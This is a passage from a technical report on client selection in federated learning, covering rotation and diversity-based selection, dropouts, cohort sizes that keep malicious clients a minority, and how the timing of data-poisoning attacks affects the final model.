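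The theorem requires the loss on every single example to be strongly convex and smooth. Two other theorems require strong convexity only for each client's loss or only for the overall loss, but they need smaller steps. Neural networks don't meet any of these three conditions. The order of clients matters less, and can be random, fixed for the whole run or determined by when clients are online, as long as each client takes part once per pass. But a pass can be long, taking 154 rounds with a million phones and cohorts of 6,500.

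Malinovsky and colleagues trained a logistic regression on a phishing dataset with 12 clients, three per round. Rotating through the clients in shuffled order got closer to the optimum than federated averaging or NASTYA, a similar method that picks each round's clients at random. When the step sizes shrank during training, NASTYA did about as well as rotation. They spread the data uniformly over the clients, so rotation had little imbalance to correct.

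*Diversity-Driven Learning* (Németh, Fanì and colleagues, 2025) includes round robin selection as a baseline in tests on skewed data. Under round robin, no client gets another turn while some other client has had fewer. It did better than random selection on four of seven image datasets and worse on three, never by more than 1.5 percentage points. Most of these runs had 24 to 30 clients, with nine training in each of 200 rounds. Each client therefore had 60 to 75 turns on average, and random selection already spread the turns almost evenly.

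*FairEquityFL* (Islam, Mahmood and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger gain. The server makes each client sit out a minimum number of rounds after a turn, brings it back after a maximum gap, and caps its total turns. On handwriting data, accuracy peaked at 70.9% within 100 rounds, compared with 57.7% for federated averaging and 67.3% for the best of the other methods. But the server also suspended clients whose turns coincided with falling accuracy, so the gain can't be credited to rotation alone.

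### Cohorts that stand in for the population

Even turns over many rounds don't make each cohort representative. A server can also choose clients whose updates together approximate what the whole population would have sent, which is the idea behind DivFL, a method from Balakrishnan, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Client Selection for Federated Learning via Submodular Maximization*. For each client $k$, the server finds the most similar client in the cohort $S$ and uses its gradient as a stand-in. The total mismatch is

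$$G(S) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \min_{i \in S} \lVert \nabla F_k(w) - \nabla F_i(w) \rVert$$

and the server looks for the cohort that makes it smallest. Finding the best cohort is NP-hard, as *Overcome Modal Bias in Multi-modal Federated Learning via Balanced Modality Selection* (2024) notes. But the problem is submodular, meaning that each added client helps less the more clients are already in, and for such problems a greedy search that adds one client at a time gives a good approximation.

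In the ten-client example, gradients are identical within each group and differ by 10 between the groups. Picking a client from the group of eight first leaves a mismatch of 2 × 10 = 20, while picking one from the group of two first leaves 8 × 10 = 80. The greedy search therefore picks a client from the group of eight and then one from the group of two, which reduces the mismatch to zero. If the server gives these two clients weights of 8 and 2, it reproduces the full update exactly.

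It could then use the same pair in every round. Participation would have a Gini coefficient of 0.8, as high as for the fixed cohort in the first section, yet the weight would settle at 2. A cohort can therefore be representative even when participation is uneven. Islam and colleagues criticise DivFL for leaving out some clients' data, which matters when clients within a group are similar but not identical.

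Computing $G$ exactly requires a gradient from every client, and client selection is meant to avoid that communication. Balakrishnan and colleagues therefore also offer a version that needs less communication. In their tests on synthetic and real datasets, DivFL converged faster than the baselines and performed more uniformly across clients. The version with less communication also beat the baselines. *Submodular Maximization Approaches for Equitable Client Selection in Federated Learning* (2024) adds each client's loss to the objective to make selection more equitable.

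### FedDiverse

FedDiverse, the method that Németh and colleagues proposed in 2025, describes each client by three numbers between 0 and 1. They concern the labels $Y$ in its data and some attribute $A$ that should not affect the answer, such as the background of a photo:

$$\text{class imbalance} = 1 - \frac{H(Y)}{\log|\mathcal{Y}|}, \qquad \text{attribute imbalance} = 1 - \frac{H(A)}{\log|\mathcal{A}|}, \qquad \text{spurious correlation} = \frac{2I(Y;A)}{H(Y)+H(A)}$$

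Here $H$ is entropy, which is highest when all values are equally common, and $|\mathcal{Y}|$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ are the numbers of possible values. $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about the other. For example, a client might have 50 photos of labradors, 45 on a beach and 5 in snow, and 50 of dachshunds, 5 on a beach and 45 in snow. Its classes and backgrounds are balanced, so the first two numbers are 0, but its spurious correlation is 0.53. A model trained on these photos may learn to recognise beaches instead of labradors.

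Clients usually don't have background labels, so they estimate them. After a short period of ordinary training, each client overfits a copy of the model to its own data with a loss function that favours easy patterns. The images this copy classifies correctly probably follow the common pairing of breed and background, and the ones it misclassifies probably don't. The client trains a background classifier on these two groups, computes its three numbers and sends only those numbers to the server. The procedure assumes the attribute has just two values.

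The server then fills each cohort three clients at a time:

1. It draws a client with probability proportional to spurious correlation.
2. It scales each client's three numbers to add up to 1 and picks the client whose numbers have the smallest dot product with those of the first.
3. It picks the client most closely aligned with the cross product of the first two, which points towards the remaining type of imbalance.

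The order of the three types changes from one group of three to the next. Németh and colleagues used a balanced test set to measure accuracy on the combination of class and attribute that the model handles worst (worst-group accuracy). Spawrious contains generated photos of dogs, and WaterBirds contains images of birds on land or water backgrounds.

| Dataset | Random | Round robin | Power-of-Choice | FedDiverse |
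|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spawrious, spurious correlation | 86.3% | 87.1% | 89.1% | 88.0% |
| Spawrious, class imbalance | 87.6% | 87.6% | 89.0% | 89.9% |
| Spawrious, class imbalance, 100 clients | 87.0% | 85.5% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| Spawrious, attribute imbalance | 85.9% | 86.2% | 86.9% | 87.3% |
| Spawrious, four breeds | 84.0% | 83.5% | 83.5% | 86.1% |
| WaterBirds | 42.4% | 41.2% | 56.8% | 54.1% |
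| Coloured digits | 92.0% | 93.5% | 92.9% | 94.0% |

FedDiverse beat random selection on all seven datasets, by 1.4 to 11.7 points. It also beat FedNova, in which every client takes part in every round, with a margin of 11.3 points on WaterBirds. Imitating full participation is not the best aim here because the population's data are skewed, with most waterbirds appearing on water, while the test set is balanced. A model trained on every client learns that skew. FedDiverse deliberately departs from the population's distribution, which is selection bias by this report's definition but helped here.

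Power-of-Choice also did far better here than in Balivada and colleagues' tests. Worst-group accuracy favors methods that focus on hard examples, and the server requested every client's loss in every round, whereas FedDiverse needs its three numbers only once. With the true numbers instead of estimates, FedDiverse's accuracy on WaterBirds would have been 58.9%.

### Matching a target mix of labels

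In *Distribution-Controlled Client Selection to Improve Federated Learning Strategies*, Düsing and Cimiano (2025) have the server draw 10 of 100 clients at random, then add up to five more, one at a time. Each time, the server chooses the client that brings the cohort's combined label counts closest to a target, which is either an equal number of each label or the population's actual label mix.

The distance between the cohort's list of counts and the target list is one minus the cosine of the angle between them. If the cohort has 80 cats and 20 dogs and the target is equal numbers, the distance is 0.14. Adding a client with 40 dogs would reduce it to 0.01, and adding one with 20 of each would reduce it to 0.08, so the server adds the first. Clients calculate and report these distances themselves, which a malicious client could exploit.

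These are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, for federated averaging. CovType is a two-class tabular dataset about forests, and a smaller $\alpha$ means labels differ more between clients.

| Data | Random only | Plus clients chosen for the population's mix | Plus clients chosen for an equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, same mix at every client | 0.951 | 0.953 | 0.954 |
| MNIST digits, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 0.919 | 0.928 | 0.932 |
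| MNIST digits, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 0.501 | 0.712 | 0.778 |
| CovType, same mix at every client | 0.747 | 0.739 | 0.737 |
| CovType, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 0.561 | 0.622 | 0.645 |

When clients have the same mix of labels, selection has no imbalance to correct and brings no consistent benefit. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the gain on digits is 0.28. FedProx, which keeps clients' models close to the shared one, achieves much of that gain without any selection. It scored 0.788 with random cohorts, and adding clients to even out the label mix raised this only to 0.805.

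The comparison also involves cohorts of different sizes, up to 15 clients versus 10. To check the effect of size, Düsing and Cimiano added five random clients instead of chosen ones, which helped less. They ran that check only at a moderate skew, $\alpha = 2$, so it is unclear how much of the large gain at $\alpha = 0.1$ comes from cohort size.

When some labels were scarce in the whole population, the population's mix was usually a better target than an equal mix. With the most severe scarcity on CovType, targeting the population's mix raised the score from 0.657 to 0.724, while targeting an equal mix raised it to 0.660. One likely reason is that a server can balance a scarce label only by repeatedly selecting the few clients that have it, and the model then overfits to their examples.

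### Three scores at 15% participation

Halleryd and colleagues, who trained three of 20 clients per round, tested two other scores besides Power-of-Choice. The first is the trace of the Fisher information matrix, which they approximate by the average squared size of the gradient over a client's examples:

$$\text{Tr}(\hat F_i) = \frac{1}{|D_i|} \sum_{x \in D_i} \lVert \nabla \ell(w; x) \rVert^2$$

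The server picks the clients with the highest values. The other score is centered kernel alignment, or CKA, which compares the internal representations $X$ and $Y$ that the client's model and the global model produce:

$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

Here the server picks the clients with the lowest similarity.

| Selection | Digits | Photographs, 50 classes |
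|---|---|---|
| All 20 clients | 95.0% | 59.8% |
| Power-of-Choice | 91.8% | 53.2% |
| Fisher information | 91.0% | 52.9% |
| CKA | 76.4% | 51.8% |

Power-of-Choice and Fisher information gave similar results, as one would expect from the link between loss and gradient size that Oort relies on.

Alongside the Gini coefficient, Halleryd and colleagues tracked the KL divergence between the labels of the selected clients, $P$, and an equal mix, $U$:

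$$D_{KL}(P \Vert U) = \sum_{c} P(c) \log \frac{P(c)}{U(c)}$$

A cohort's label imbalance is 0 if all labels are equally common and 0.69 if the cohort has equal numbers of five digits and none of the other five. On digits, the imbalance fell to a low level under Power-of-Choice and Fisher information but stayed higher under CKA, which also selected clients the least evenly. On photographs, all three rules at first selected mostly the same few clients. Power-of-Choice and Fisher information then moved toward selecting all clients equally often, but CKA did not.

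Halleryd and colleagues say that the Gini coefficient and KL divergence predict accuracy. The results on digits support this, but on photographs CKA was only 1.4 points behind Power-of-Choice, even though CKA's selections stayed concentrated. Every rule was at least 6.5 points below full participation, so cohort size mattered much more than the choice of rule. Halleryd and colleagues add that the gap is narrow when half the clients take part, but give no figures.

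None of the three rules compares the selected clients with each other, so none directly selects for diversity. CKA picks clients that differ from the global model, but these may all differ in the same way. In the ten-client example with $w = 2$, it would pick the two clients at 10. DivFL or FedDiverse would have tested the case for diversity more directly.

### Slow devices, dropouts and the time available

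Rotation slows training when it gives turns to slow or unreliable clients. *Edge AI in Highly Volatile Environments* (Zaland, Awaysheh and colleagues, 2025) trained image models for 50 rounds, using 20 of 50 clients in each round. When device speeds were fixed, choosing the clients with the fastest processors meant using the same 20 in every round. On Fashion-MNIST with similar data at every client, this took 30% less time than random selection and was just as accurate (80.5% against 80.1%). When each client had only two of the ten classes, it took 28% less time, but accuracy was 61.6%, compared with 68.1% for random selection.

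Zaland and colleagues then redrew every device's speed in each round, which is what they mean by volatility. The 20 fastest clients therefore changed from round to round, so choosing for speed rotated clients about as evenly as random selection did. A rule that divided each client's speed by one plus its number of past turns rotated them slightly more evenly. On handwritten characters with skewed data, training took 6.4 hours and gave 38.6% accuracy with this rule, compared with 5.3 hours and 36.3% with the fastest processors, and 7.3 hours and 38.2% with random selection. They conclude that fair selection was slower than choosing purely for speed, but it was also faster than random selection.

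In those experiments, clients slowed down but never dropped out. *Stochastic Client Selection for Federated Learning with Volatile Clients* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2020) simulated dropouts with 100 clients in four equal groups, whose clients returned an update 10%, 30%, 60% or 90% of the time. The server invited 20 clients per round. On average, random selection yields 9.5 updates per round, and inviting only the most stable clients yields 18.

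Their own method learns from experience which clients respond. It guarantees every client a minimum chance $\sigma$ of an invitation and divides the remaining places by record:

$$p_i = \sigma + (k - K\sigma)\frac{v_i}{\sum_j v_j}$$

Here $k = 20$, $K = 100$, and $v_i$ grows each time client $i$ returns an update. With $\sigma = 0$ only the record counts, and with $\sigma = 0.2$ selection is random. These are the results for CIFAR-10 photographs over 2,500 rounds, with 80% of each client's images from one class:

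| Selection | Rounds to 45% | Rounds to 55% | Rounds to 65% | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same 20 stable clients | 246 | 817 | never | 57.8% |
| By record, $\sigma = 0$ | 307 | 636 | never | 61.0% |
| Half by record, $\sigma = 0.1$ | 362 | 767 | 2,252 | 65.6% |
| By record for 625 rounds, then random | 307 | 631 | 2,127 | 65.5% |
| Random | 472 | 930 | 2,156 | 65.2% |
| Power-of-Choice | 689 | 1,517 | never | 60.5% |

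The best policy depends on when training has to stop. Training reaches 45% accuracy almost twice as fast with the 20 stable clients as with random selection. With the stable clients, it reaches 55% only slightly faster and never reaches 65%. Power-of-Choice did badly because clients that often drop out contribute little to the model, so their losses stay high and the server keeps selecting them.

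Rotating clients can improve the model even when the data are not skewed. When Huang and colleagues gave every client a random sample of all classes, training on the 20 stable clients reached a final accuracy of 60.6%, compared with 71.5% for random selection. The stable clients held only a fifth of the images, and the model had learned all it could from them within 2,500 rounds. Zaland and colleagues saw no such loss with similar data, but they stopped after 50 rounds and their fixed cohort held 40% of the data.

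A client's speed and stability also don't measure how useful its data is for training. That may be why rotation improved the final result in these experiments, while giving clients equal turns lowered the accuracy of Oort's model by seven points. Oort scores clients partly on their data, so the turns it withheld were less valuable. *Client and Training Data Selection for Computationally Efficient Synchronized Federated Learning* (2026) considers both speed and data by estimating training times while balancing both the classes in each round and the staleness of data. With 10 of 50 clients per round, its method converged better than other selection schemes.

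Dropouts also make it slow to collect equal numbers of updates from all clients. Under random selection, Huang and colleagues' most stable clients received as many invitations as the least stable but returned nine times as many updates, which gives the updates a Gini coefficient of 0.36. To get one update from each of the 100 clients, a server would need about 400 invitations on average. That would take at least 20 rounds, compared with five for a shuffled pass without dropouts, and would yield at most five updates per round, about half as many as random selection. Switching from stable clients to random selection after a quarter of the rounds avoids much of this delay. In their experiment, it reached 55% accuracy about 300 rounds sooner than random selection throughout, with no loss of final accuracy.

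## How likely is it that attackers dominate a round?

Robust aggregation protects a model only while malicious clients are a minority of the cohort. Suppose three attackers in a cohort of five return 50 for some weight and the two honest clients return 1.0. The server would receive the same five numbers if the three clients returning 50 were honest and the other two were attackers, so no rule that uses only this round's updates can be right in both cases. Many rules fail with fewer attackers because the server has to decide in advance how many malicious updates to allow for. The trimmed mean in the earlier example failed with two attackers among five clients. Krum, a rule that keeps the single update closest to its neighbours, needs at least $2f + 3$ clients to cope with $f$ attackers, so it can cope with only one in a cohort of five.

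A cohort can have a malicious majority even if most of the population is honest. Let $n$ be the number of clients, $b$ the number of malicious ones and $\hat n$ the size of a randomly drawn cohort. The number of attackers in the cohort, $X$, follows the hypergeometric distribution:

$$P(X = i) = \binom{b}{i}\binom{n-b}{\hat n - i} \Big/ \binom{n}{\hat n}$$

If four of 20 hospitals are malicious and the server draws five per round, the chance that at least three of the five are malicious is (4 × 120 + 16)/15,504, or 3.2%. Over 100 independent draws, the chance of at least one such round is $1 - 0.968^{100}$, or 96%.

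### Small cohorts over many rounds

The risk is easiest to see with one client per round. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, point out that a single malicious client then controls the whole update, so training is safe only if the server never draws one. Over $T$ rounds the chance of that is

$$\left(1 - \frac{b}{n}\right)^T$$

With 10% malicious clients, it is 35% after ten rounds, 0.5% after 50 and practically zero after 500.

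Cohorts of a few clients are not much safer. In *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning*, Maric and Abbas (2026) simulated 200 clients, each online 2% of the time, and made 15% of them malicious. Rounds averaged four clients, and in 21% of rounds at least a third of the clients were malicious.

Such a round breaks the aggregation rule's guarantee, but it doesn't always ruin the model. In a second simulation, attackers reversed the sign of their updates and the server took the median. With 30% of clients online, the squared error fell below 0.001, and with 3% online it levelled off at around 0.01. Skipping every round with fewer than eight clients removed the error spikes but slowed training. Saving updates until eight had arrived also removed the spikes, with little loss of speed. These were small simulations with a single attack,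 and a cleverer attacker could do more damage with the same majority.

### How many clients a round needs

Allouah and colleagues derived how large a random cohort must be to keep attackers below the tolerated number $\hat b$ in every round, with the confidence $p$ that the server wants. The derivation has three steps.

The first is a standard bound on the hypergeometric distribution. The chance that attackers make up a share $\alpha$ or more of one cohort is at most

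$$e^{-\hat n D(\alpha,\, b/n)}, \qquad D(\alpha, \beta) = \alpha \ln\frac{\alpha}{\beta} + (1-\alpha)\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{1-\beta}$$

$D$ is zero when the two shares are equal and grows as they move apart.

The second step adds up the risk over all rounds. The chance of at least one bad round in $T$ is at most $T$ times the chance in a single round. Requiring this to be no more than $1 - p$ gives

$$\hat n \ge \frac{\ln\left(T/(1-p)\right)}{D(\hat b/\hat n,\, b/n)}$$

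This is awkward to use because $\hat n$ appears on both sides. The third step therefore sets $\hat b$ just below half the cohort, the most that any rule can tolerate. Allowing for rounding, the threshold is

$$\hat n_{th} = \left\lceil \frac{\ln\left(4T/(1-p)\right)}{D(1/2,\, b/n)} \right\rceil + 2$$

For 10% malicious clients, 500 rounds and 99% confidence, $D(1/2, 0.1)$ is 0.511 and the logarithm is ln 200,000 = 12.2. Dividing the logarithm by $D$ gives 23.9, which rounds up to 24, and adding 2 gives 26 clients per round.

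| Malicious share of the population | Clients needed per round |
|---|---|
| 10% | 26 |
| 20% | 57 |
| 30% | 143 |
| 40% | 601 |

The number of rounds matters much less than the share of attackers. Training for 5,000 rounds instead of 500 raises the first figure only from 26 to 31. The formula doesn't include the population size, so 26 clients are enough whether there are a thousand phones or a million. Random cohorts of 6,500, the size Google uses for Gboard, would very probably avoid a malicious majority for 3,000 rounds even if 46% of all phones were malicious.

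The second step doesn't require independent rounds, so the threshold also applies to shuffled passes, where each cohort on its own is a random draw. But if each round uses only one client, a shuffled pass is certain to include every attacker once.

The threshold is conservative. For a large population with 10% malicious clients, an exact calculation shows that 17 clients per round are enough for 99% confidence that attackers never dominate in 500 rounds. Allouah and colleagues also proved that cohorts fail too often if they are smaller than the threshold by more than a constant factor, but that factor is large. With 20% malicious clients, their lower bound rules out only cohorts of three or fewer, far below 57.

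### What the experiments tested

In their first experiment, Allouah and colleagues trained an image model for 500 rounds on part of FEMNIST, the handwriting dataset, with 150 clients, 30 of them malicious. They varied the number of clients per round from 1 to 56 in steps of five. Training failed with fewer than 30 clients per round.

This result depends on an assumption about the attack. When the number of attackers in a round was below the tolerated number, they only reversed the sign of their updates. Above it, the researchers assumed that the attackers had taken over and let them set every weight in the model to zero. A network of this kind can barely learn from all-zero weights, so one bad round was enough to end a run. The experiment therefore shows when bad rounds occur, but the harm they do follows from the assumption.

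For this population and tolerance, the hypergeometric distribution puts the chance of at least one bad round in 500 at 88% with 16 clients per round, 61% with 21, 6% with 26 and 2% with 31. Failure at 21 is therefore expected, but failure at 26 would have been bad luck. In a later FEMNIST experiment, also with 30 malicious clients and with 26 clients per round, accuracy against the stronger attacks rose with the number of training steps each client took.

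Further runs used the thresholds from the formula, with 15 malicious clients out of 150. On FEMNIST, the server drew 26 clients per round for 500 rounds and set the aggregation rule to tolerate 11 attackers. On CIFAR-10, it drew 29 clients per round for 1,500 rounds and set the rule to tolerate 13. The attackers used four methods. By exact calculation, the chance of drawing more than 11 attackers at any point in the FEMNIST run was about one in 100,000. These runs therefore tested how well the rule copes with a malicious minority, averaging fewer than three clients per round.

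Attackers can do harm even when they are a minority. *DROP* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) tested seven existing defences against backdoors when 20% of clients were malicious and had tampered with only a small part of their data. None gave consistent protection across ten combinations of learning rate, batch size and training length. The median and a variant of Krum failed because the poisoned updates were too similar to ordinary ones.

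### Diminishing returns from larger cohorts

Above the threshold, a larger cohort still improves the guarantee. Attackers who stay within the tolerated number cause an error that further training doesn't remove, and with a good aggregation rule the bound on it is proportional to

$$\frac{\hat b}{\hat n}\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{E} + \zeta^2\right)$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise in clients' gradients, $E$ the number of local training steps and $\zeta^2$ a measure of how much honest clients' data differ. The share of attackers in a large random cohort stays close to their share of the population, so the server can set a lower $\hat b/\hat n$. The table gives the lowest safe setting for 10% malicious clients, 500 rounds and 99% confidence, calculated from the condition above for a large population.

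| Clients per round | Share of attackers the rule must tolerate |
|---|---|
| 26 | 42% |
| 50 | 34% |
| 100 | 26% |
| 369 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 15% |

The share can never fall below 10%, the attackers' share of the population. Allouah and colleagues prove that the returns from sampling more clients level off beyond a second threshold, which is 369 clients in this case and 186 when 20% of clients are malicious. Going from 26 to 100 clients cuts the bound by more than a third, while going from 369 to 1,000 cuts it by less than a fifth. Without attackers, the main error term keeps shrinking as cohorts grow. Their experiments had 150 clients, fewer than either threshold, so they couldn't test this levelling off.

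### Keeping a random cohort

The sample-size formula can also be used to compare keeping a cohort with redrawing it. A cohort that stays together has the same number of attackers in every round, so $T$ should count draws rather than rounds. The figures below are calculations, not published results. They assume 500 rounds, a large population with 10% malicious clients, and a server that draws clients at random, regardless of past performance.

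| Server draws a new cohort | Draws | Clients needed for 99% confidence | Chance of any malicious majority with 5 clients | Length of each bad spell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every round | 500 | 26 | 98.6% | 1 round |
| Every ten rounds | 50 | 22 | 35% | 10 rounds |
| Once | 1 | 14 | 0.9% | 500 rounds |

Keeping the same cohort makes a malicious majority much less likely to occur at all, but if one does occur, it lasts. With five clients per round, the expected number of rounds with a malicious majority is 4.3 under all three policies. Attackers are also expected to take 250 of the 2,500 turns under each policy.

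The policies spread the risk differently. If one bad round destroys the model for good, as in the first FEMNIST experiment, a server should redraw clients rarely. If the model can recover from a bad round, frequent redrawing replaces a small chance of total failure with a near-certainty of a few brief attacks, and the damage depends on when they occur.

If the server draws 14 clients once and keeps them for all 500 rounds, there is a 77% chance that the group includes at least one attacker, who then takes part in every round. The model also learns from only those 14 clients' data, which lowers its accuracy when data differ across clients.

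### Why the formula doesn't cover cohorts chosen by score

All these calculations assume that every possible cohort is equally likely. *FedLNS* (2026), which describes a defence for federated language models, makes this assumption explicit. It uses the hypergeometric distribution to estimate how many attackers are among the clients the server has seen so far, which works because every client is equally likely to be sampled.

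A selection score is such a preference. Suppose a server picks the 26 clients with the highest reported losses from a population of 150 that includes 15 attackers. If all 15 report very high losses, they take 15 of the 26 places in every round, even though the formula gave 99% confidence for these numbers. A good trust score could instead make attackers rarer in the cohort than in the population. In either case, the server would need to know how likely the score is to admit attackers, which $b/n$ doesn't measure. The figure of 14 clients is for a random cohort, so it doesn't apply to one kept because of its scores.

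Unequal availability causes the same problem without any score. Maric and Abbas give the expected share of attackers among participants when malicious clients take part with probability $p_B$ and honest ones with probability $p_H$:

$$\frac{b\,p_B}{b\,p_B + (n-b)\,p_H}$$

If 10% of clients are malicious and are online three times as often as the others, they make up 25% of participants on average. At that share, each round needs 87 clients instead of 26 under the formula. Maric and Abbas also warn that rounds may not be independent. Satellites, for example, come into range on a schedule, and an attacker could use past participation to predict when few honest clients will be online.

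### Limiting the harm of a malicious majority

Large cohorts make malicious majorities unlikely. Another approach is to limit what these majorities can do when they occur. *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once* (Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues, 2023) uses clipping, which shortens any update that exceeds a maximum length.

The server keeps a running estimate $g$ of the overall gradient and uses it to move the model from $w_k$ to $w_{k+1}$. In an ordinary round, each selected client reports only how much its own gradient changed between the two models, $\Delta_i$. The server clips these changes, combines them with a robust rule and adds the result to its estimate:

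$$g_{k+1} = g_k + \text{Agg}\left(\left\{\min\left(1, \frac{\lambda}{\lVert \Delta_i \rVert}\right)\Delta_i\right\}\right), \qquad \lambda = 2L\lVert w_{k+1} - w_k \rVert$$

$L$ limits how fast gradients can change as the model moves. If $L = 1$ and the model has just moved by 0.1, an honest client's gradient can have changed by at most 0.1, and the limit $\lambda$ is 0.2. If an attacker sends a change of 50, it is cut to 0.2. Even a cohort of only attackers can therefore shift the estimate only slightly, and the limit shrinks as the model converges and its steps get shorter.

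These small shifts could still add up, because each estimate builds on the last. So with a small probability $q$, the server runs a larger round in which clients compute gradients on all their data and the estimate starts afresh. Allouah and colleagues say this requires occasional full participation, but the proof requires only a cohort large enough to keep attackers within the tolerated share even if it included all of them. With 15 attackers among 150 clients and a rule that tolerates 40%, 38 clients are enough. With a million phones and the same shares, the larger rounds would need 250,000.

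Allouah and colleagues also object to the error that remains after long training. In the proof, it is proportional to $\zeta^2/q$, which they say is worse than necessary by a factor of $1/q$. To limit computation, $q$ should be about the batch size divided by the number of examples per client. With batches of 32 and 1,000 examples per client, about one round in 31 is a larger one, and dividing by $q$ makes the error term about 31 times as large. The term is zero only if all honest clients have equivalent data.

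Malinovsky and colleagues first tested the method under that condition. Fifteen honest and five malicious clients all had the same dataset, and the server drew four per round. They designed an attack in which malicious clients behave honestly until they have a majority, then push the model back to its starting point. At least three of the four clients are malicious in 3.2% of rounds, by the hypergeometric formula. Those rounds were enough to keep the model from making progress without clipping, but it converged to the exact solution when clipping was used.

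They trained neural networks on handwritten digits, with data that differed between clients. Clipping did at least as well as no clipping, and without it neither of the two robust rules they tried withstood the push-back attack. These runs used a simplified version of the method, and that version has no proof. The proof for the original requires uniform random selection, and they leave other participation patterns to future research. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization*, a 2026 thesis that presents the method again, argues that other provably robust methods need nearly full participation or extra assumptions.

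### Using the updates of absent clients

*Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada, 2025) keeps attackers in the minority by including unselected clients in the calculation. Its method, DeMoA, stores each client's latest momentum, a running average of its gradients. In each round the server replaces the stored values of the selected clients, shrinks those of the others slightly, and applies a robust rule to the whole set. If five of 25 clients are malicious, five of the 25 values the rule is applied to always come from attackers, even when the only two clients selected in a round are both malicious.

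Otsuka and colleagues tested this with 25 clients, five of them malicious. On CIFAR-10, each client had a 10% chance of taking part in a round, so attackers outnumbered honest clients in about 7% of rounds. Federated averaging with a robust rule collapsed in the first epoch. The simplified clipping method usually stayed stable but was less accurate than DeMoA, which had the highest final accuracy in most settings. DeMoA did badly with some aggregation rules. Otsuka and colleagues attribute this to low participation combined with too many attackers for those rules.

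The proof covers far fewer attackers than the experiments. In the example Otsuka and colleagues give for typical aggregation rules, the share of malicious clients must be below $1/(600(1-r))$, where $r$ is the participation rate. At 10% participation this limit is 0.19%, about a hundredth of the 20% they tested. A single attacker among 25 clients violates the condition, though they call it mild because it doesn't tighten towards zero as participation falls.

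DeMoA also requires storing a vector as large as the model for every client and recognising each client when it returns, so it suits a group of hospitals much better than a million phones.

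## Does it matter how often and how late attackers take part?

Each round starts from the previous round's model, so a malicious update can affect the model long after its sender stops taking part. How much harm remains at the end depends on what later clients do. Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020) ran an early experiment on this question in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*. They trained image models for 200 rounds, drawing five of 50 clients at random each round. The malicious clients used label flipping, which means they changed the labels on all their images of one class, for example from dog to cat, and then trained normally.

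The table shows the drop in recall in percentage points. Recall here is the share of test images from the attacked class that the model classifies correctly.

| Malicious clients | CIFAR-10, dog to cat | Fashion-MNIST, trouser to dress | Fashion-MNIST, shirt to T-shirt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 0.1 | −1.0 |
| 4% | 3.2 | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| 10% | 7.9 | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| 20% | 25.4 | 2.4 | 9.8 |
| 30% | 49.5 | 40.3 | 19.9 |
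| 40% | 69.2 | 45.4 | 39.0 |
| 50% | 69.2 | 42.0 | 43.4 |

With 40% malicious clients, the CIFAR-10 model no longer recognised any dogs, but its overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%.

The lower rows describe poorly protected systems. *Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) reports that researchers usually assume an attacker has either taken over less than 1% of real devices or added fake clients amounting to more than 10%. Applications such as Gboard have protections against large numbers of fake clients. When 2% of clients, or one in 50, were malicious, label flipping had almost no effect.

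### Early and late attackers

Tolpegin and colleagues limited when the malicious clients, 10% of the population, could take part. When these clients took part only before round 75, recall fell during those rounds, recovered quickly afterwards and ended at about the level of an unpoisoned model. In a few CIFAR-10 runs, convergence took an extra 50 to 100 rounds.

When the malicious clients took part only from round 75, recall swung widely from round to round. If a cohort had three or four more attackers than the previous one, recall could drop by 40 to 60 points, and it could rise by as much when the number fell. The quality of the final model therefore depended heavily on the last cohort.

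| Attack | Final recall, attacker in the last round | Final recall, no attacker in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, airplane to bird | 73.9% | 82.5% |
| CIFAR-10, automobile to truck | 77.3% | 89.4% |
| CIFAR-10, dog to cat | 57.5% | 73.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST, trouser to dress | 84.3% | 96.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, coat to shirt | 51.5% | 89.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST, shirt to T-shirt | 49.8% | 73.2% |

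If five of 50 clients are malicious, a random cohort of five has a 42% chance of including at least one of them. A server that releases the model straight after the last round therefore runs a 42% risk of releasing it just after an attacker has taken part.

A later study, *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024), found slower recovery. In its CIFAR-10 runs, 10% of clients were malicious but supplied 60 to 90% of the updates while they were active. Honest clients repaired the model when the attack covered only the first 120 of 200 rounds. An attack in the last 60 rounds did more damage to the final model, and poison from late rounds could stay effective for another 30 to 50 rounds. Wei and colleagues add that an attack usually needs several rounds to take effect, so one that starts too late also fails.

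The two studies probably disagree partly because different amounts of poison had built up. The quick recoveries that Tolpegin and colleagues saw often followed a single bad cohort, while in the later runs attackers dominated many rounds in a row. The studies are also not independent, since Ling Liu co-wrote both.

Early poisoning isn't always harmless either. *Critical Learning Periods in Federated Learning* (2021) cites work on centralised training in which blurred images in the first epochs lowered final accuracy no matter how long training continued. *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025) reports that after a severe attack, a federated model may fail to regain its accuracy after several rounds without attackers. Its method saves a checkpoint after each approved round and returns to it if the clients' losses get much worse. This check would probably miss a backdoor, which barely changes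 those losses.

### Why poison fades

*Neurotoxin* (2022) explains the fading with a model in which the attacker has changed a single weight. In every later round, honest clients may move that weight back, so the chance that the change survives falls with each round.

A simple calculation shows how timing and frequency combine. Suppose honest clients remove a fraction $a$ of a weight's error in each round, and a round with an attacker also adds an error of $p$. If attacks come every $g$ rounds for a long time, and the server releases the model $h$ honest rounds after the last one, the remaining error is

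$$\frac{p\,(1-a)^h}{1-(1-a)^g}$$

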